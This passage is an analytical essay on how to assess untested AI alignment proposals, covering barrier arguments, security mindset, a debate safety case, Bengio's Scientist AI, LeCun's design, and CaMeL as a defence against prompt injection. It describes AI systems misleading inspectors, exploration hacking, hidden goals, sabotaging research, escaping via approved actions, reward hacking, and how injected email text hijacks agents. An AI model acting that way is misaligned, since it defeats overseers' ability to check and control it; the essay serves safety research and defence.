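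Readers found it easier to assess a narrower argument about AI systems that write plans for people to approve. Rewarding plans that sound effective will produce effective plans, including harmful ones, while rewarding plans that look nice encourages the system to mislead whoever reads them. One reader, who had called Yudkowsky's own version shallow, said he found this kind of argument persuasive. B could also act on it by keeping the inspector's verdicts out of the training, since training on them would teach the system to get past the inspector.

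### Missing the hard part

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) applied a barrier argument to his colleagues' proposals one after another. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, though people later invented birth control.

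One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at any chosen goal through the turn, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is a harder concept than diamond. Another proposal was to train a second system to read what the first one knows. Soares thought the second system would probably stop understanding the first once the first invented its own concepts, and B's inspector might fail in the same way. A third was Eric Drexler's idea of splitting AI into narrow services. Soares said that this avoids the problem, and that somebody else's undivided system would end the world first. Wentworth hoped to find a format that all minds use for their concepts. Soares doubted that this would work but agreed that it was aimed at the right problem.

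He made clear that he was answering imaginary versions of his colleagues and wasn't giving his full arguments. Nearly everything in the post depends on the sharp left turn. When his imaginary opponents say he is too confident about it, he asks for their solution, and he complains that another has only objected to the problem's existence. But such an objection is a good reply to a barrier argument, because people who doubt that a barrier exists don't have to explain how they would get past it.

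Let c be the probability that the barrier is real and covers the design, and r the probability that the design works otherwise. The design's overall chance of working is then (1 − c)r. For L's engine, c is so close to 1 that r hardly matters. Someone who puts c at 0.7 for the sharp left turn and r at 0.2 for B's inspector should give the inspector a 6% chance of working. That is low, but it may be enough to justify a few months' research.

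*Cat-Belling Problems* generalizes Soares's complaint. The title comes from a fable in which some mice decide to hang a bell on the cat, and an old mouse asks who will do it. In Yudkowsky's sequel, fastening the bell takes five seconds, and the cat kills any mouse that comes near within half a second. The young mouse responds by describing glow-in-the-dark paint for the collar. Yudkowsky thinks many alignment plans similarly put a lot of work into the easy steps and none into the one that decides whether the plan can succeed.

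Yudkowsky's main AI example is debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and people judge who is right. He asked Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose it, what property the judges need, beyond being unbiased, that coin flips lack. According to Yudkowsky, Irving called it a good question and said he might have to get back to him.

The question is a good one because a majority vote is less reliable when judges share their mistakes. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no matter how many judges are added. A commenter answered that the judges' verdicts only need to be correlated with the truth, which coin flips aren't. That answers the question but doesn't explain how to get rid of the shared errors.

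Another commenter mentioned a method that can sometimes get the right answer from a group whose majority is wrong. It asks people for an answer and for a guess at what others will say, then picks the answer that is more popular than people expected. Most people may say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know that it's Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong, so Harrisburg does better than expected. This works only if some of the judges know the answer, and it may be no use for judging alignment plans. Still, it shows that the claim "a mistaken majority can't produce the right answer" has exceptions, unlike conservation of momentum.

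Yudkowsky also warns that a critic can demand too simple an answer. He imagines a prosecutor in the Scopes trial, the 1925 case about teaching evolution, who insists on hearing when a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. The right answer describes a long series of small changes, and the prosecutor would refuse to listen to it. Yudkowsky had planned to list the cat-belling problems in AI and explain why each is central, but he gave up and posted the bare list, presumably the one in *AGI Ruin*. One commenter asked what the actual conservation laws of alignment are and said the nearest candidate was a hand-wavy argument about consequentialism, which seems about right.

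### Ideas that might have worked

Critics who reject every plan that misses the hard part will sometimes reject a good one. A commenter who did not want to defend bad alignment proposals pointed out that people often solve problems well enough by avoiding the hard part, as the delivery firm's programmer does by settling for routes that are nearly the shortest. Other readers continued the fable. In one version, the mice dust the floor with the glowing paint and follow the cat's footprints to find out where it sleeps. In another, a woman finds the finished collar and puts it on the cat herself.

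A design with a small weakness fails if something keeps testing it, whereas a route that is 1% too long only wastes a little fuel. Suppose B's inspector wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, and the system submits a thousand different harmful plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance would be higher for a system that learns from its rejections.

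The lack of a guarantee that a design will work is no reason to drop the idea, since almost all research lacks one. But a critic has a good reason not to rely on the design if something will search for its weak point and find it, provided the critic can say what would do the searching.

Repeatedly repairing a design is also risky, because the inventor may stop only when it is too complicated for him to see the next flaw. Yudkowsky suspects this is how L came by his compensators. If an inventor tries a hundred equally worthless designs and each assessment contains a random error, the one rated highest will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is.

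Yudkowsky also complains that some designers stay vague about what their AI will do, so they can describe it as powerful when someone calls it useless and as limited when someone calls it dangerous. B can check for this without building anything. B would be doing it if B told A, who asked about safety, that the inspector allows only twenty fixed actions, but told a customer, who asked what the system was for, that it allows any action. A can fairly reject that design before it is built, because no single system fits both descriptions.

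### Flying machines, atoms and circles

People arguing about whether to reject an idea early tend to cite history. Yudkowsky cited flight and nuclear energy against those who called Friendly AI impossible. A lack of imagination doesn't fully explain why experts doubted those two technologies.

In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine that could carry a man through the air would need some new metal or some new force. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. This is correct if the shape, materials and speed stay the same. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with large, light wings and a small petrol engine.

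In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had in mind the method of the time, which was to fire particles at atoms, and he was right about it. Nearly all the particles miss, so it uses far more energy than it releases. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. A reactor based on this idea was running in Chicago by the end of 1942.

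Other early rejections have held up well. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect an angle, or any machine that supposedly ran forever. Squaring the circle means constructing, with compass and straightedge, a square with the same area as a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible only in 1882, and physicists didn't establish conservation of energy until the 1840s. The Academy had neither result, but it had seen years of bad submissions, and it turned out to be right about all four. But around the same time, Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues told the Academy that a meteorite villagers had seen fall from the sky was an ordinary stone struck by lightning.

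None of this gives a base rate, the share of such rejections that turn out to be mistaken. People remember Rutherford because he was wrong, and forget most of those who correctly rejected an invention. Suppose experts reject 1,000 ideas and are wrong about 20 of them. If people remember 90% of the mistakes and 1% of the correct rejections, they'll remember 18 mistakes and about 10 correct rejections, so the experts will seem to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time when the true figure is 2%. A collection of failed perpetual motion machines is biased the other way. To get a base rate, someone would have to list the rejections before knowing how they turned out, and decide which of them resemble the rejection of an alignment plan.

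The cases are more useful for showing how a barrier argument goes wrong. Newcomb and Rutherford each relied on a true premise that didn't cover the design that worked.

### When the proposer has to answer

A can make B answer a barrier argument before anyone builds the inspector, but A first has to state the principle behind the argument exactly enough for B to tell whether a given step breaks it. A also has to support the principle with evidence other than A's own reputation, show that it covers the inspector, and state any assumption about how the system will be trained or how suddenly it will improve. The principle must not rule out things that people can already do.

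If A does all this, the burden of production passes to B, who has to name a step in the design that the principle doesn't cover or an assumption that is false. Until then, other researchers can reasonably spend their time on something else. B doesn't yet have to show that the whole design is safe, and A still bears the burden of persuasion for the claim that no design can work. If A does only part of this, the argument still counts as evidence, and the formula (1 − c)r gives a rough estimate of its strength.

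A's actual argument was that a system much more capable than its checkers could always mislead them. That would rule out things people can already do, such as checking a sudoku that a genius has solved. Shamir's theorem shows that even a weak computer can question an expert with unlimited computing power and catch almost any lie about a very wide range of mathematical questions. A could instead make the narrower claim that the inspector can't check plans whose harm would show only months later, in places it can't observe. B would then have to either explain how the inspector recognises those plans or have it block every plan that might be one.

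## What should the author of an untested design have to supply?

B can't answer A's objection about delayed harm yet, because the sketch leaves out how the inspector judges a plan. A can't take the objection much further either, because whatever attack A describes, B can reply that the finished inspector would catch it.

Computer security specialists presume that a new design is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. They expect its author, who is in B's position, to give a short argument for why it should withstand attack.

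### Flawed until attacked

The rule comes from experience in cryptography. Bruce Schneier, who wrote a leading textbook on the subject, says, "Anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." So an author who finds no flaws in his own system has shown very little. Schneier asks authors to show him what they have broken, because someone who has found flaws in other systems is more likely to have noticed any in his own.

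Arbital applies the same rule to AI safety. Most bridges that competent engineers design turn out fairly well, so checking the design is a precaution, but most new ciphers fail. Arbital says to expect new AI safety proposals to fail too, partly because earlier ones have failed as complete solutions.

One failed attack isn't enough to overturn the presumption that a new design is flawed. Suppose 95% of new designs have a fatal flaw, and a good team would find it nine times out of ten. A design that survives one team's attack still has about a 66% chance of being flawed. If it survives three teams whose searches are independent, the chance falls to about 2%. Real teams learn many of the same techniques and miss some of the same things, so the true chance after three attacks would be higher.

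Authors can also be reluctant to search properly for ways their designs could go wrong. Arbital's example is the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its observations would do science and make art. Science does reveal patterns that let people describe data more briefly, but the system could earn the reward more easily by encrypting an endless string of zeros, so that it looks random, and then revealing the key, which makes the whole string compressible to almost nothing. Schmidhuber may not have looked very hard for a strategy that would earn more reward than the activities he valued.

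The presumption is a default for relying on the inspector, not for researching it, so B's proposal doesn't have to survive years of attack before anyone reads it.

### A reason why it holds

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, explains why a list of patched holes is a poor substitute for an argument. In one example, a careful programmer worries that an attacker will read the password file, so he encrypts it. But the computer needs the key to check a password, so the key must also be on the machine, and an attacker who can read one hidden file can probably read another. Hiding seven keys in seven places would hardly help, because a method that finds two of them will probably find the rest.

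It is better for the computer to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still doesn't have a password, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it. Yudkowsky thinks removing assumptions like this is a deeper skill than "ordinary paranoia", his term for imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time.

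Yudkowsky accepts that extra defences can help if the main one fails. But he says that if an amateur applied twenty of his own ciphers in sequence, an intern at the US National Security Agency would crack them all in an afternoon. Extra parts can even weaken a design. Arbital gives the example of the German Enigma cipher machine, whose designers added a part in 1926 that sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. As a result, the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which was extremely useful to codebreakers.

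Yudkowsky suggests writing down the argument for a system's safety as plain factual statements and asking of each one, "Do I really believe that?" For example, "every password has at least 50 bits of randomness, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses" is a better statement than "nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope. Fifty bits means at least 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion, equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses have at most about one chance in 1,100 of succeeding. The limit of a trillion guesses needs support too. If each connection has to wait a second between guesses, an attacker who keeps 300,000 connections open for a month can make only about 780 billion.

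An argument written out like this is easy to attack. A critic could point out that someone who steals the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computer, with no enforced delay between them. At a billion guesses a second, he would get through all 2^50 passwords in 13 days. The author would then have to make a change, such as choosing a hash function that takes much longer to compute.

B's sketch has the beginnings of a good argument. The inspector blocks whatever nobody has authorised, which Yudkowsky recommends over listing what is forbidden because the author then doesn't have to foresee every harmful action. But he would object to the arrangement as a whole. In MIRI's dialogue he says that developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something, and shouldn't count on clever defences to ensure it finds nothing. If the system behind the inspector is looking for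 ways to do harm, he would tell B to build a different system. That is good advice if B knows how to build one. Otherwise, the inspector might still be useful as a second line of defence, though B first proposed it as the solution.

### The case for ordinary care

One reader, who had recently taken a computer security course, thought Yudkowsky made the subject too mysterious. The reader believed that software has so many holes because most organisations don't practise even ordinary paranoia. Attackers got into one company where the reader had worked because an engineer used the standard print function instead of a version that makes users' input safe to display. Anyone could have caught the mistake by searching the code for the standard function. Another company hired expensive consultants after a large data breach but never took a basic step that would have prevented the same kind of hole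 from recurring. The reader also doubted that people either have security mindset or lack it, since the course's exam marks formed one cluster, not two.

The dialogue already contained a partial reply. Yudkowsky agrees that shallow defences are often worthwhile, and says that programmers have to guard against both obvious passwords and obscure bugs. But he doesn't think ordinary care is enough against capable attackers. He even says that people without the deeper skill always fail to secure a complex system, though he offers little evidence that they always do.

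The two views can be combined fairly easily. Ordinary care would have been enough at the reader's company because a safe print function already existed and the engineer only had to use it. Programmers can likewise get password hashing from a standard library. People who design safety schemes for AI have far fewer tools like these, so a promise to be careful is worth less from B than from a web developer. B should still use the tools that exist, such as the standard ways of stopping one program from altering another.

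### What a proposal should contain

A proposal should state the following seven things before anyone runs a test. The examples are what B might write about a version of the inspector that allows only a fixed list of actions.

1. The failure it targets. "The system takes a harmful action that nobody authorised."
2. The mechanism that blocks the failure. "The system can act only by sending requests to the inspector, which carries out requests on the approved list and drops all others."
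3. The assumptions. "The system has no other way to act, it can't change the inspector or the list, and no sequence of approved actions does serious harm."
4. Where the hard part has gone. "The inspector no longer has to understand plans, so the hard part is choosing the list."
5. A result that would refute it. "Somebody finds a sequence of approved actions that copies the system to an outside computer."
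6. The cheapest informative test. "Give security researchers the list and a week to find such a sequence on paper."
7. The cost in usefulness. "The system can't do any job that needs an action missing from the list, which rules out writing and running new programs."

The requirement about the hard part lets B answer Soares's complaint that plans tend to avoid it. A design often moves a difficulty elsewhere, which can be progress if the new problem is easier. If B states in advance what result would refute the design, B will find it harder to dismiss a successful attack by saying the inspector was never supposed to handle it.

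Supplying all this meets only the burden of production, so it entitles B to a detailed reply. An author at an early stage can write "unknown" beside an item, which helps a critic more than a vague assurance would.

### A safety case with blank boxes

In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author starts with that overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The author also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the argument. Nobody can complete a safety case for an untested design, because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, but its author can sketch one and show where the evidence would go.

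Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, did this for a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research. They consider the danger that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The system runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the system work for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper and then reset the data centre.

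The developers train the system through debates between two AI models. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one debater breaks the argument for an answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They follow a single branch of the argument down to a claim simple enough for a model that imitates human judges to assess. The outcome determines each debater's reward, and the designers try to choose the rules so that neither debater can gain by being dishonest.

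The argument for safety depends on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well are wrong in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit.
- The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues explain how each of these could fail. For example, a debater might deliberately avoid a strong strategy during training so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. They think this is the main reason debaters might not reach their best play, but they admit it's mostly a hunch and leave the box for evidence blank. They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking. They also leave a blank box beside the assumption that small errors in the estimated probabilities won't change the final answer.

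Yudkowsky had asked Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, what property the judges need that coin flips lack. According to the sketch, the judges' systematic error has to stay below some limit, since only random mistakes average out over training. Irving and his co-authors don't know the limit, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Yudkowsky might not find this answer satisfying, but it identifies a hard part of the problem.

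To show that a few errors can't do much harm, the author has to limit the number of errors in each run, because a low average error rate doesn't rule out a cluster of them. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a system that behaved perfectly for nine runs and took ten bad actions in the next would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues propose using debate to assess every action and retraining the system at regular intervals, but the retraining helps only if it comes before the tenth bad action.

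They conclude that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques", and that it probably wouldn't apply to the most dangerous systems, where a single error could be catastrophic. So the sketch doesn't show that anything is safe, but it is a very good proposal because a critic can choose one claim and work on it.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would rather not build agents at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without goals of its own. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine gives the probability that a statement is true, taking account of how well the data support each theory. The design resembles the tool that Karnofsky wanted, but Bengio and his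 colleagues describe much more fully how it would work.

Language models first learn to imitate what people write. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record that somebody wrote a statement, and the system would treat its truth as a separate unknown. Users could then ask whether a plan will hurt people, rather than what a person would say about it.

A Scientist AI could also serve as B's inspector. It would estimate the probability that another system's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. A predictor that capable would answer A's point about weak checkers, if someone can build it without also giving it goals.

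The 2025 paper gives several reasons to think that hidden goals are unlikely. One is that the system favours theories with short descriptions, and a theory containing a hidden agenda needs a longer description. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data are considered. That penalty applies to the theories in the world model, but a goal could also develop inside the neural network that approximates the answers. The paper argues that the network would have no computing power to spare for scheming, but it also says that this threat needs more research.

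A later paper offers a more formal argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Otherwise it might learn to manipulate people, for example because they become easier to predict. The paper then proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make a specified harm too likely even with a guardrail in place:

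chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

When all possible predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the upper limit is 100%, so the formula is no help.

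The formula follows almost directly from the definitions, so the hard part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many wrong estimates that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favors such a pattern. The weakness is that many errors can have one cause. A network with a single hidden goal could make a thousand errors that all help the same harmful plan, even though independent errors would be very unlikely to do so.

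The 2026 paper argues that such a network would still have to produce the same rare pattern of errors, so the limit covers it. That is true, but it doesn't show how rare the pattern is among networks that predict well, or whether training favours it. Somebody would have to measure both, probably in small networks first.

The paper also states what it leaves out. It counts a prediction as honest if it fits the available data, so the guardrail could still miss a danger that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Its method for turning ordinary text into records of who said what is so far only a list of requirements.

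A common objection to proposals like this is that companies will build agents anyway, because agents are more useful. Bengio and colleagues expect that too, which is one reason they offer the system as a guardrail. They also acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers.

Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing the Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the formal argument, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is true of the predictor, the whole system becomes less useful whenever the guardrail withholds a good answer. The statement also says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. Later the same month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training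 and evaluating the system's main components.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, does want to build agents. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system that plans before acting. One module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the result, and a cost module scores that result. The system adjusts the actions to get the lowest cost it can find, carries out the first one, and plans again.

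The designers set part of the cost module, called the intrinsic cost, and training can't change it. LeCun has since said that a system like this would have built-in guardrails, such as a rule against a household robot waving its arms near people while holding a knife. He argues that the system has to stay within the guardrails because it chooses actions only by minimising its costs.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that the design has an unsolved technical problem. The paper doesn't describe the intrinsic cost in enough detail for anyone to program it. It makes some brief suggestions, but Byrnes argued that an AI built on them would probably not care about human welfare and would try to escape human control. He thought a safe intrinsic cost might be possible, but that nobody yet knew how to write one for a system that could do scientific research.

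LeCun generally answers such worries by saying that engineers will improve the guardrails step by step, as they did with jet engines, and that societies already shape people's behaviour by writing laws. This is persuasive for the robot with the knife, because a camera can detect knives and people, and the manufacturer can correct a bad rule. It is much less persuasive for a rule against deceiving people, because the designers would first need a way to measure deception. His answer also assumes that the designers will be able to correct the system after a serious mistake. And the guardrails work only as well as the world model does, because they won't penalise a harmful plan if the model fails to predict the harm.

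In 2025 researchers at Meta, including LeCun, used a world model trained mostly on video to plan simple movements for robot arms. That was a useful test of the planning, but it didn't test any safety objectives, because the robot's only objective was to match a picture of the goal.

### How the proposals compare

In the table, "met" means the authors have stated an item clearly enough for someone to criticise it, whether or not they are right. "Promissory" means they have not yet supplied it.

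| Requirement | Debate | Scientist AI | Objective-driven AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure it targets | Met: sabotage of AI research | Met: hidden goals in the predictor | Partly met: clear for narrow cases such as the knife |
| Mechanism | Met: debate training, offline use and regular resets | Partly met: the training rule and guardrail are clear, but the method for converting text is promissory | Partly met: the planning is clear, but the safety objectives are promissory |
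| Assumptions | Met: listed, some with no evidence yet | Met: listed, with arguments but little testing | Promissory for the safety objectives |
| Where the hard part has gone | Met: preventing exploration hacking and getting good human judgement | Met: keeping C and R small | Promissory: Byrnes had to point to the intrinsic cost |
| Refuting result | Met: the defeaters | Partly met: proposed experiments on the assumptions | Promissory |
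| Cheapest informative test | Partly met: many possible experiments, with no cheapest one chosen | Partly met: experiments proposed, with the main components still to be trained and evaluated | Promissory for safety |
| Cost in usefulness | Partly met: no outside connection, and no questions about values | Partly met: some withheld answers, with no estimate of how many | Promissory |

Each proposal could be put through a fairly small test that could expose a serious problem. For debate, researchers could train a small model to hold back its best strategies and see whether the proposed methods detect this. For the Scientist AI, they could train many small predictors that are about equally accurate and check whether their mistakes about harm tend to be in the same direction. LeCun's colleagues could write one safety objective as a program and invite people to find a harmful plan that it scores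 as safe.

### What the critic owes in return

A critic who wants people to reject a design has to identify either a failure in the design as its author states it or a false assumption. For example, the critic could point out that the approved list includes sending email, so the system could send out a harmful program in twelve innocent-looking pieces. The author can then address that failure. A critic who says only that "the system will find a way round it" hasn't identified a failure or a false assumption.

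If a proposal is too vague for this, the critic need only say which item is missing. Byrnes could have stopped after pointing out that the paper didn't specify the intrinsic cost, but he also explained what would go wrong if someone followed its suggestions.

The critic doesn't have to describe a complete disaster or offer a better design. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that crashes it as a security flaw, even if nobody knows how to exploit the bug, because the crash proves that the code doesn't work the way they thought. Likewise, if A finds one request that the inspector approves but B said it would block, B can't dismiss the finding on the grounds that the request was harmless.

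Sometimes an experienced critic suspects a flaw but can't explain it. Arbital recommends asking people who claim to be experts in AI safety what flaws they have found in other proposals, preferably flaws that anybody can verify. A good record is a reason to look harder at the part of the design the critic suspects, but someone still has to find the flaw.

After B repairs the design, A can ask whether the repair removes an assumption or only blocks one attack. Banning email attachments only blocks one attack, because the system could put the program in the text of the messages. If B instead lets the system send only a few fixed messages, at times it doesn't choose, the design no longer assumes that the inspector can recognise a harmful email. If B keeps adding checks without removing any assumptions, A can reasonably stop reviewing the design and keep presuming it is flawed.

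## Has prompt injection been shown to be unfixable?

B's inspector is hypothetical, but researchers have built a fairly similar program to deal with prompt injection. A prompt injection happens when an AI system obeys text it was only supposed to read. For example, an assistant summarising an email might treat a sentence in the email as an order from its user. This matters most for agents, which can send messages, move money or change files. Some security specialists say there may never be a complete fix, while others have built a system meant to give strong guarantees against the problem.

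### One stream of text

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the email all go into the same sequence. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to ignore any orders in it, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt. The centre published the post on its blog in December 2025.

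David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a web form, the database may treat part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value, so the visitor can still enter a false address but can't change the command. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

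Mixing commands and data in a single stream doesn't by itself make the problem unfixable. A Python program also mixes them in one stream of characters, and the computer keeps them apart because the language has exact rules about quotation marks. A language model has only a learned tendency to follow some text and ignore other text, and nobody can check how the model will respond to every possible email. This is a good explanation of why developers can't guarantee that today's models will resist prompt injection, but it doesn't prove that building a model that reliably separates commands from data is impossible.

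### How much people have claimed

David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be", and later says there is "a good chance" of this. In one place he goes further and argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so the risk can't be mitigated. He presumably means that nobody can eliminate the risk, since much of the post is advice on reducing it. He says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

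Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which is a forecast. It also said that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees, meaning ones that hold every time, "challenging", which is much weaker than "impossible". OpenAI would presumably rather tell its customers that it had solved the problem, so the admission is good evidence that it hadn't, but weaker evidence about what anyone else might invent.

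Fortune (2025) reported the next day that Brave, another browser company, had warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable. That claim is about existing browsers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) claims that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. It then examines which tasks more limited agents could do safely.

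None of these sources offers a proof that prompt injection is unfixable. Their claims are closest to "every design in this class fails" in the earlier table, where the class is systems that rely on a language model to tell instructions from data. Defences that try to recognise malicious text have tended to fail once attackers adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, found that designs that restrict where values may come from were the most resistant.

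### How CaMeL works

One of those designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

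1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees what the email says.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
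4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that recipients must be trusted. If the user has already approved the address, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it asks the user.

Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, had proposed the split between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that in his version the second model might return the wrong address, and the program would then send the message there even though none of its steps had changed. Willison accepted the criticism. The labels and rules in steps 4 and 5 repair this flaw and remove an assumption, because the rule about recipients no longer depends on the second model getting the address right.

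Willison also liked that CaMeL doesn't use another model to detect attacks, because attackers will look for the 1% that a 99% accurate detector misses. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) said that CaMeL "seems like an important advance".

### What it guarantees

CaMeL sets the possible actions before the email can influence them, which security researchers call control-flow integrity. The reminder program has no step that deletes files, so nothing in the email can make it delete one. If the program has an "if" statement, the email may still affect which branch runs, but it can't add a branch. The rules also restrict where each value may go.

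These guarantees hold only if the user's request is genuine, the interpreter works correctly, and somebody has labelled the sources and written the rules properly. People can check each of these conditions separately, and none of them requires a model to recognise a malicious email. This makes CaMeL easy to criticise, as the previous section's requirements were meant to allow.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the information it handles is true. If a report misleads the second model, the user may get a false summary. CaMeL also offers little protection to a user who tells an agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, because the user has made the file the instruction. Garby, Gordon and Sands note in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that both CaMeL and their own system failed on a request like this. CaMeL's designers regard such requests as outside the problem they set out to solve.

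Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues as saying that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." Someone has to write and update the rules, and users who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds rules like these hard to think through.

A more technical criticism is that CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter enforces the rules. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks secrets. For example, if a program skips a step because a bank balance is low, a later step may reveal the low balance, and the interpreter doesn't always label this information as secret. They built a system with similar labels and used proof-checking software to verify its guarantee. So this seems to be a fault in the interpreter that careful work can repair without abandoning the architecture.

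### What it costs

Researchers usually test how much work CaMeL can still do by running it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel. They can run the tasks with or without attacks.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o with the CaMeL defence completed 53.6% of the tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded. These figures come from the CaMeL team because Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce them. In their own runs, GPT-4o without a defence completed 83% of the tasks, but 58% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which raises the cost roughly in proportion.

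Two teams reran CaMeL in 2026. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested a rival design and used an adapted version of CaMeL. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the rules switched on and then off, using GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Published result with GPT-4o, from Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 53.6% | 0% |
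| Adapted version, Ma and Schmid | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, rules on, GPT-5.2, Garby and colleagues | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, rules on, MiMo-v2.5, Garby and colleagues | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Banking, rules off, GPT-5.2, Garby and colleagues | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, rules off, MiMo-v2.5, Garby and colleagues | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |

The table leaves out attacked banking runs that never finished. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates have margins of error above 20 points either way. Still, turning on the rules cut completion by almost half with both models.

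The split between the two models provided most of the protection in the banking tests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the program for the user's task would not normally contain. The rules are meant for the other combinations, where the program already includes the action and the attacker only has to change a value, such as the recipient.

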